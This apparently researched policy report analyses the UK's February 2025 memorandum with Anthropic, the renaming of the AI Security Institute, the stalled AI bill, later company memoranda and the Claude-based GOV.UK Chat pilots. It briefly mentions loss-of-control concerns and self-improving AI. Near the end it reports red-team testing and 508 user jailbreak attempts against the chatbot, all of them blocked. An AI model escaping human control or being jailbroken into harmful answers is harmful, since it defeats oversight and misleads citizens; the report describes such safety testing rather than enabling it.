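# The UK government's February 2025 memorandum of understanding with Anthropic

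## What did the UK and Anthropic agree in February 2025?

On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, signed a memorandum of understanding "on AI opportunities". A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of shared intentions, and this one is voluntary and not legally binding. Kyle signed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran British AI policy. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models and the assistant built on them. The UK government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) the next day. It is only about 400 words long. In it, the two sides say they are exploring how AI could improve online public services and will continue their existing research into AI risks. They also name areas where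 they might work together later.

### Before the memorandum

That existing research went back to November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* records that 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI safety there. In *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed nine companies, including Anthropic, that agreed to let government agencies test their next models before and after release. On 2 November the British government turned a taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). It had set up the taskforce that spring with an initial £100 million.

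AISI had no power over the companies it was to study. Under its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it was not a regulator, would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. Its work depended on access that companies chose to give. The government set out four areas for early testing:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, for example with chemical weapons or cyber-attacks
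- effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards on a model
- the risk that people lose control of a capable system

The earlier taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector. That job stayed with policy officials in DSIT rather than passing to AISI, so from the start AISI studied the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) while another part of the ministry looked for ways to use it.

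By early 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their public release. Anthropic was one of the companies that took part. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

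Labour came to power in July 2024. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that he had that month commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, to write a plan for getting economic benefit from AI. Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) made 50 recommendations. The government published it on 13 January 2025, a month before the memorandum, and accepted 47 of the 50 outright in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025).

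Several of those 47 recommendations look like early versions of what Kyle and Amodei would sign. Recommendation 33 was for "two-way partnerships" with AI suppliers, through which officials would learn what was coming and companies would learn what the public sector wanted. Recommendation 50 was for a new unit that could partner with private companies to increase Britain's stake in frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* reproduces wording that names the unit UK Sovereign AI. Ministers also listed among their "quick wins" an AI tool that would make citizens' dealings with government more personal. In the same response, they promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models (the AI bill) and said they intended to give AISI a statutory basis.

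### The week of the signature

The AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. It ended with a leaders' declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the UK and the US did not sign. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

The UK government gave two reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the text but that it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not go far enough into "harder questions" about national security. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, was less specific, telling Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree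 with". In July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the spokesperson's two reasons in nearly the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and reporters asked whether the UK was simply following the US. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman replied. "This is about our own national interest" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Britain did sign other documents in Paris. Clark's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

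The stated reasons fit the declaration. The phrase "national security" appears nowhere in it, and on governance the signatories mostly note existing UN, OECD and G7 efforts and call for better coordination. But the reasons don't explain why the UK refused to sign a text with so little in it when most of the other governments present accepted it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Clark said that British negotiators had worked to get text that balanced opportunity with security. No minister or spokesperson identified in these statements the passage that kept the UK from signing.

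Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum two days later. On Friday 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), whose work would cover AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

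It is harder to tell how much changed than the new name suggests, partly because Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change" but also spoke of a "renewed focus". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is not quite right, because the 2023 list of things to test included biased outputs and discrimination, and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that AISI had invited grant applications on such subjects, so on paper the remit shrank. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their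 makers claim).

Loss of control remained a concern for the institute. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He repeated the point more mildly in the letter to Onwurah. His Munich remarks do not match Meyer's account, which said the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok".

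Kyle used the word "security" to cover serious threats to the country and its people, including any that come from the models. The word may have misled people, because the government had defined AI security more narrowly in the founding paper of 2023, as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, theft and disruption. Most of the institute's work would have fallen outside that definition. As in 2023, the institute had no power over releases. Kyle told the Munich audience that its testing was "not a barrier to market access".

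### The text, clause by clause

The memorandum has three short sections. In the first, a preamble, both sides call AI a "defining opportunity" and say they want to work together on its responsible development and deployment.

Section II has the nearest thing to commitments. In its first clause, the government and Anthropic "are collaborating to explore" how advanced AI tools could improve the way people in the UK get government information and services online. The aim is to advance good practice in the public sector's use of frontier AI. Exploring is all that the parties undertake to do: there is no service to build, no department to build it in and no date. (Anthropic has since described an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, as building on the memorandum.)

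The second clause sets out principles that will guide whatever results from the work: responsiveness to public needs, "privacy preservation" and building trust. Only the government commits to prioritising them.

In the third clause, DSIT and Anthropic say they "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. "Continue" is accurate, given the joint test of Claude a few months earlier, but the clause does not specifically mention testing or access to models before release. The memorandum neither strengthened nor weakened the voluntary arrangement that began at Bletchley, and Anthropic remained free to withdraw from that arrangement.

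Section III is a list of areas in which the two sides "intend to deepen" the partnership by looking for further opportunities. There are four, and the word "including" leaves the list open:

- **Science.** Using AI to speed up research, by combining Anthropic's capabilities with British strengths in "R&D and data assets".
- **Supply chain and infrastructure.** Securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure. This is the shortest entry, and no role for either party appears in it.
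- **The innovation economy.** Drawing on Anthropic's systems and tools to support start-ups, universities and other organisations.
- **Situational awareness.** Using Anthropic's Economic Index, a body of data the company had launched that same week, to see how AI is entering the economy.

The last of the four is the most concrete, because the index already existed. Anthropic builds it from anonymised conversations with Claude, so it is evidence about what Claude's users do. How useful it is to a ministry planning for the whole British workforce depends on how typical those users are.

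Under its closing clause, the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". The second phrase is clumsy, but it most naturally means that signing neither obliged the government to buy from Anthropic nor ruled it out. Any purchase would need its own contract. Either side could stop cooperating without breaching anything, and a rival supplier could not cite the memorandum as proof that Anthropic had already won work.

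The memorandum sets no budget, deadlines, review date or end date, and it includes no measure for judging whether the collaboration succeeded. The gap on data is perhaps the most notable, since one clause is about citizens' dealings with government and another is about British data assets. The only words on protecting personal information are "privacy preservation". The text doesn't specify what data Anthropic might receive, where it would be held or whether the company could train models on it. These omissions are unsurprising in a statement of intentions, since a contract would usually cover such details, but they mean that the memorandum by itself gave Anthropic no right to any public data or public money.

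The memorandum also omits three words that a reader might expect: "Claude", "safety" and "regulation". Its body uses "opportunity" or "opportunities" six times and "risks" twice. These word choices are easy to overinterpret. "Safety" would have appeared if the institute had kept its old name, because the third clause refers to it in full as the "AI Security Institute". The memorandum is dated 13 February, but Kyle announced the new name on the 14th, so either the drafters knew about the change in advance or someone updated the text before publication.

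The memorandum also has no clause on what happens if one of the parties ceases to exist, as DSIT did in July 2026 when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI all moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, went to the culture department. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake, partly because it separated AI policy from the digital service. DSIT had signed for both online services and AI research, which now belong to different departments. The memorandum created no legal obligations, so the new ministers can decide how much weight to give it.

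### What the announcements added

Much of what people thought the memorandum contained comes from the statements issued alongside it. DSIT's press release of 14 February is mainly about the renaming of AISI, and the Anthropic news appears further down. In it, officials wrote of an "agreement" and a "partnership" but never used the word "memorandum". Although the release announced the two events together, Kyle did not mention Anthropic in the published text of his Munich speech or in his statement to Parliament ten days later.

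The UK government also described the partnership as the work of the new Sovereign AI unit, which Clifford had recommended. This was a little surprising, since ministers had said in January that the unit's task was to support "national champions", and Anthropic is a San Francisco company. Lord Vallance, a minister, later offered Parliament a rationale (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that Britain was not aiming at simple self-reliance, and that memoranda with the leading developers were a way to secure "resilient access" to their models and some influence over them.

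The other addition was a promise to seek similar agreements, which the government kept. By March 2026 it had also signed memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere, according to *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026). Anthropic's memorandum was the first, and it gave the company no exclusive position.

The signed text refers only to "advanced AI tools", but Anthropic named Claude in its public statements. In the press release, Amodei looked forward to exploring how "Anthropic's AI assistant Claude" could help government agencies. Anthropic's own announcement went further, stating that the collaboration "will focus on" Claude's potential to improve access to government services. The company also listed public bodies that already used its models. One British body on the list, Swindon Borough Council, had a Claude-based tool before the memorandum that turned complex documents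 into easier formats for people with learning disabilities.

Several reporters then described an intention to explore as if it were a purchase. Hersey (2025), in *US AI developer partners with UK government on sovereign AI*, departed furthest from the text, writing that the government had "appointed" Anthropic to develop its plans for sovereign AI and that the company "will also supply" its assistant to government agencies. Neither claim appears in the memorandum or the press release. Hersey probably confused the unit that arranged the partnership with the work the partners would do. Coulter (2025), in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand, partners with Anthropic*, wrote that the UK was "recruiting" the company. Meyer called it "a major deal", but added that it was not exclusive and that nobody had mentioned financial terms.

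Timing may account for some of this. Hersey's and Meyer's articles both went online at 00:01 London time on 14 February, which suggests that they worked from an advance copy of the press release and may not have seen the memorandum. Timing doesn't explain the error in The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance*, which quoted the non-binding clause but still concluded that Anthropic's tools would be the "default" for British start-ups and universities. The memorandum says "drawing on" those tools, without suggesting any preference for them over anyone else's. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* came closest at the time, reporting that there were no firm announcements and that "this was more of an MOU". It also noted that the government had begun a chatbot trial with OpenAI the year before.

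## Was it a turn from safety regulation to industry partnership?

Few people who commented on that week in February 2025 discussed the memorandum. Most were discussing the UK's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration or the renaming of AISI, and they disagreed about what these decisions meant.

### How observers read the events

Some commentators thought Britain was following Washington. Meyer wrote that AISI's revised mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House in January. Meyer based this on the renaming, the Paris refusal and a resemblance between Kyle's talk of unleashing AI to grow the economy and JD Vance's speech in Paris. The Stack similarly placed Britain alongside the "laissez faire" US and against the EU, and added that the government had also aligned itself with Anthropic.

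Kyle did not pick up the language of growth from Vance, since he was already writing of an AI blueprint "to accelerate growth" in a letter to Chi Onwurah on 29 January, before the summit (Kyle, 2025). He enclosed the final International AI Safety Report with the letter. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the Manchester researchers Critch and Luke argue that the Paris refusal had domestic roots. They point to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which presented light regulation as a British strength, and to a wider push for deregulation under a government desperate for growth. The dates support them up to a point, since Kyle commissioned the plan in July 2024, months before Trump won the election. But ministers promised to consult on the AI bill in their response to that same plan, so the growth policy alone doesn't explain why the bill then stalled.

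The Law Gazette observed that the two governments had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". The British spokesperson complained that the text did too little on governance and national security, while Vance complained of too much precaution. This counts against "lockstep" only if the spokesperson gave the real reason, which is hard to check because no minister identified the passage the government objected to.

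In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet accepted the British explanation and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Meyer's. They thought the French hosts had sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and had left companies no slot in the programme to follow up the safety commitments they made at the previous summit, in Seoul. In their view, the British refusal and the continued funding for AISI could show a "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". They already used AISI's new name, so the renaming had evidently not changed their minds. They called this one possible interpretation, and it was a fair one at the time. The fate of the AI bill counts against it, though, because a government that found the Paris text too weak on safety had good reason to press on with its own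 law.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was more concerned with which harms Britain had stopped examining than with whom it was following. He told Meyer that the government appeared to be signalling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with them if AISI did not. Kyle's answer that other DSIT programmes were addressing the issue was only partial, because the main programme he named supports the development of remedies for bias, which is different from having a public body examine frontier models for it.

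Later evidence mostly favours Birtwistle. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI, while taking "important steps" on some risks, "especially around national security". In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners went further, telling the prime minister that the government's approach may systematically overlook human rights. Still, Birtwistle described a narrower remit for AISI, a research institute that had never regulated bias, so the change was not a retreat from regulating it.

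In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. He said this on 11 February, two days before Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum, and his main concern was misinformation. Credibility is difficult to measure. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee still described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, although that was a domestic assessment.

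The government held that little had changed. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". He overstated the continuity. Under Sunak, as Meyer pointed out, AISI had also looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion, and at bias in systems used for transport and emergency services.

Meyer, however, was wrong about loss of control. Writing to Onwurah on 24 February, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the full extent of these risks was unknown and that the country must not ignore them. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle's letter is evidence of the institute's intended remit, which was what Meyer had questioned, though not of what the institute did.

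The memorandum's reputation as a turning point comes more from its date than from its contents. Of these observers, only The Stack drew a conclusion from the text, and it misread the clause on start-ups and universities. Meyer reported the Anthropic agreement but argued for "lockstep" from other events. Coulter covered the agreement and the renaming in one article and wrote that Labour had "stepped away from calls to regulate AI" in favour of improving public services, but did not base that on the memorandum. Birtwistle and Hogarth were talking about AISI, and Campos, Touzet, Critch and Luke were talking about Paris. Kyle's letter to Onwurah doesn't mention Anthropic.

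The shared press release and the use of AISI's new name in the memorandum show that some of the timing was deliberate, but they are evidence of little more than a joint announcement. The memorandum also has a separate origin in the Action Plan's recommendations for partnerships with AI suppliers, which ministers had accepted in January. The Paris refusal and the memorandum came two days apart, but no other connection between them is documented.

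### The AI bill

The UK had no AI safety law in February 2025, so any turn away from safety regulation was from regulation the government had promised but not introduced. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace how successive governments left AI to existing regulators, who dealt with it at the point of use, and, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models. Labour promised to fill that gap when it took office in 2024, but had not done so when they wrote.

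Kyle promised in November 2024 to legislate within the next year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the bill would have made companies keep to the voluntary testing agreements of November 2023. Anthropic's voluntary commitment to testing would have become a legal duty.

On 24 February 2025, the day Kyle wrote to Onwurah about AISI's new name, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. As Jackson summarised the report, anonymous Labour sources said the purpose was to please the Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* said there were three sources and put more weight on the fear of deterring investment by American technology firms. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* said ministers feared a backlash from Washington. The law firm Lewis Silkin's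 *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) added the words "if at all". All four accounts probably rely on the Guardian's report rather than confirming it independently.

DSIT did not confirm the motive. A spokesperson told the Guardian that the government still intended to legislate and would hold a consultation "in due course". Onwurah, a Labour MP, was not reassured. Her committee had asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, whether the bill was missing because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach.

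The Guardian's report is better evidence of alignment with Washington than anything Meyer could cite ten days earlier. It is the only evidence here that people inside the governing party gave Trump as the reason for a decision. But the sources were anonymous, and the bill was already late. City AM wrote that ministers had originally planned it for before Christmas, when Trump had won the election but not yet taken office. None of these accounts connects the bill's delay to the agreement with Anthropic.

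More postponements followed. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, again relying on the Guardian, reported a delay of at least a year while Kyle prepared a larger bill that would also cover copyright. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech (the government's annual programme of laws), which sources thought might come in May 2026. Yet in October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a much smaller bill, whose scope the government had described as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, UK Parliament transcript, 2025). That scope is hard to reconcile with the larger bill, and ministers may not have decided what the law was for. The consultation was also rumoured to have slipped into the new year. In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who had introduced his own AI bill, was still asking the government for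 its assessment of the case for one (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

By then the bill's supporters were asking for different things. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a law that would cover the whole life of an AI system, ban some uses, require prior approval for others and create a single oversight body with power to punish. This was far broader than the original idea of compulsory testing for a few frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, was closer to that idea. It listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models, require incident reports or halt a release. It also said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a model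 before the public did.

Ministers did not accept the case for a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to a lawyer, John Buyers, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also gives no one the power to test a model for danger.

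Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, described AI's dangers in much stronger terms than his ministers did. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), issued on 30 November, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. He asked companies only for transparency and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government had set no timetable for a bill.

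Burnham's position suggests that deference to Trump is an incomplete explanation. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that in September he had asked the UN for a single set of global standards for frontier AI, hours after Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Burnham was a prime minister willing to disagree with Trump that publicly, but he still did not bring forward the bill. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, noted that the same speech included a British-American partnership on AI defence, so Burnham was not breaking with Washington either. Alignment with the US had also never required Britain to give up testing. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, a technology agreement of September 2025, the two governments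 promised to bring AISI and its American counterpart closer together and to improve understanding of the most advanced models.

In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave another reason for rejecting a law that would require independent tests. He argued that frontier AI comes mainly from the US and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology it needed to defend itself if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and for such evaluation to become an established requirement, much as it is in aviation or medicine.

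Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI gives some indication of how large the risk that Reynolds described is. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The figure was 11% in the EU, which does have an AI law. So some loss of access is real, but the gap between the two figures is modest, and the figures alone do not show how much of it is due to regulation.

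His argument suggests how the missing bill and the partnerships could be related without one having caused the other. Vallance defended the memoranda as a way to secure access to models that Britain does not make. Reynolds opposed compulsory testing because he feared losing that access. Both policies follow from dependence on foreign companies, and a government that felt this dependence strongly would probably have adopted both even if Kyle and Amodei had never met.

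Ministers have not entirely ruled out compulsion. In October 2026 they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from attack. Smith, who opposes the amendment, wrote that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and penalise those that refused. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the purpose more narrowly, as understanding AI-related security incidents and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November, and Burnham conceded that it would not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. If Smith has read the amendment correctly, it is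 still closer to a legal testing power than anything the government produced under the name of an AI bill.

### The memoranda that followed

The other half of the phrase, "to industry partnership", is more accurate, though AISI's testing had depended on the companies' cooperation since 2023. After February 2025, the government wanted to work with them on a wider range of things.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) came in July. It has a wider commercial and political reach than Anthropic's, with possible projects in justice, defence and education, and possible OpenAI involvement in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government had set aside for data centres. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* (2025) followed in December. Under that agreement, the plans of Google's London-based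 AI laboratory include a version of its Gemini model built around England's national curriculum. NVIDIA and Cohere also signed memoranda.

The security passages in these three texts grew as the government formed more partnerships, which suggests that it was not trading safety for partnership.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on risks | "Will continue" existing work with AISI | Will collaborate; may explore "safety research" with AISI | Joint research on "AI safety, security and societal resilience" |
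| AISI's access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; a new information-sharing programme is possible | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Personal data | "Privacy preservation" | No provision | No processing between the parties without a separate agreement |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Future purchases | Not prejudiced | Not prejudiced | No advantage or disadvantage; no intent to create conflicts of interest |

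The Anthropic memorandum did not include the word "safety", but the OpenAI text that July did, so the omission in February was a poor guide to what the government would put in such documents. The Google DeepMind text also covers indicators of accelerating AI progress, a subject close to the one Burnham would raise a year later.

The change is partly a matter of wording. OpenAI's security section relies heavily on the phrase "may include", and "priority technical access" does not necessarily mean access before release. Anthropic's clause is brief, but that does not show how much AISI tested Claude. All three agreements are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind makes the strongest promise of access, but it can still withdraw that promise, which the AI bill would have prevented.

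## What has the partnership produced in public services?

Two separate products on GOV.UK use Claude. One is an assistant for jobseekers, which Anthropic announced in January 2026 and describes as building on the memorandum. The other is GOV.UK Chat, a question-answering tool that the Government Digital Service (GDS) began building in 2023 and later moved to Claude. Anyone with the GOV.UK app can now use Chat, but there is no public evidence that jobseekers have used the assistant.

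### The assistant for jobseekers

Anthropic calls the assistant "agentic", meaning it should guide a person through a process as well as answer questions. It would start by helping people entering or returning to work, giving them career advice, helping them find training, explaining what support exists and directing them to the right service. It would also remember earlier conversations, though users could control what it kept and opt out at any time.

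The plan is older than the announcement. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum, DSIT published a notice to suppliers, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025). It followed the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method of the AI Opportunities Action Plan:

- **Scan.** Officials learned what agentic AI could do through "two-way partnerships" with suppliers. DSIT wrote of this stage in the past tense.
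- **Pilot (2025/26).** DSIT would test whether an agent was useful and workable for people aged 16 to 34 who were making decisions about education, apprenticeships and careers.
- **Scale (2026/27).** An agentic version of GOV.UK Chat would go to all users, provided that the pilot had gone well. DSIT could stop the work at set points within and between the stages.

The memorandum looks like one of those Scan partnerships. DSIT didn't name its partners in the notice, but exploring AI for online services was the main thing Anthropic had just agreed to do.

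Anthropic still had to win the pilot in a competition, which DSIT opened on 18 August 2025 with the tender *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). Bids were due by 12 September. DSIT valued the contract at £0 and expected the work to run from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. The trade association techUK explained in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the winner would run the pilot for free, with a "clear pathway to production deployment", and that DSIT would probably pay other suppliers later for supporting work such as security and testing.

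It is harder to establish why Anthropic won. In March 2026 DSIT's public page for the procurement listed the two notices from 2025 but no award notice, so it did not show how many companies had bid or how they had scored. A separate entry in the government's contracts database, Contracts Finder (2026), records £99,000 for cloud engineering on a "GOV.UK Agents initiative" between January and March 2026. That may be one of the paid contracts techUK expected, but the description of the work does not mention Anthropic or jobseekers.

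Anthropic said its engineers would work alongside GDS staff so that the government could "independently maintain the system". This is a sensible aim, but the independence would only be partial. Civil servants can learn to maintain the code, the tests and the connections to other services, but not Claude itself, so without Anthropic they would have to rebuild the assistant around another model.

When the government announced the project, Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the pilot was due to begin "later this year". In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Anthropic was developing the assistant. In September the official guide to the app, GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), listed GOV.UK Chat among its features but no assistant for jobseekers. There is no known announcement that a pilot has started. A small or unpublicised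 one may have started, but the contract's planned first year ended on 1 October, so any pilot after that date would have needed the extension.

### How GOV.UK Chat works

GOV.UK Chat does a simpler job and is much better documented, most fully in DSIT's official record of the tool, *GOV.UK Chat*, from October 2025. Software first rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, email address or card number. Claude then classifies the question. If published guidance might answer it, the system searches about 700,000 passages from GOV.UK for those closest in meaning to the question, and Claude writes an answer from them. A language model checks the answer for tone, quality and personal advice before the user receives it with links to the source pages.

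Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes its answer from what the search finds, so GDS can improve the answers a good deal by improving the search, without changing the model.

The record also gives some details about data that the memorandum left open. GDS uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for customers, and keeps it within GDS's own Amazon account. GDS stores questions and answers for 12 months. It does not train the model, and it did not give any third party access to data for developing the tool.

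### The two pilots

GDS built its first prototype in July 2023, 19 months before the memorandum, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Hundreds of invited users tried it later in 2023. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK and that the system sometimes presented false information as fact. Some users also dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

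Two larger pilots followed. GDS described both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or recorded | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Model | Probably OpenAI's | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Answers GDS reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

The web pilot appears to have used an OpenAI model, but this is an inference. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, wrote that Chat first used the same technology as ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, but gave no date for the change. Computing reported in February 2025 that the government began a chatbot trial with OpenAI in 2024, which matches the web pilot. If the inference is right, about 94% of the people in the two pilots used an OpenAI model.

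The two pilots also had different users. GDS aimed the web pilot at people who used GOV.UK to run a business, as it explained in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). In the app pilot, it gave iPhone users a test version of the GOV.UK app. Comparing the pilots therefore doesn't show how the two companies' models compare.

GDS reported that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest, and credited both its own data scientists and "advances in the underlying AI models". Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, and many answers failed because they covered only part of the question. But GDS had also changed the search, the instructions to the model and the handling of unclear questions. It did not publish a test comparing the old and new models with everything else held constant, so nobody outside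 GDS can tell how much of the 14-point gain came from Claude.

There is a hint that much of Chat's performance does not come from its language model. GDS said that Chat scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that Chat runs on the same language model as Anthropic's own chatbot. GDS did not list the assistants it compared, but if Anthropic's chatbot was one of them, Chat's advantage over it came from the search and the checks around the model.

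GDS's survey of app users provides limited evidence because only 45 people responded. Of those, 73% (33 people) found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Even if they were typical of all 641 users, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. In the 2023 test, nearly 70% had found the prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied. On this evidence, users liked Chat about as much after two years of work as they had at the start, although its answers had become much more accurate. Slow answers may be part of the reason, since they took 10.7 seconds on average and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster ones.

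Users tried 508 times to "jailbreak" Chat, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and GDS said Chat's safeguards stopped every attempt. AISI had attacked the system before release and found it resilient, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

### Release, and how much credit the memorandum deserves

GDS opened Chat to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall put registered app users at 563,000 that week, which means just over 1% had tried Chat, though most had presumably never heard of it.

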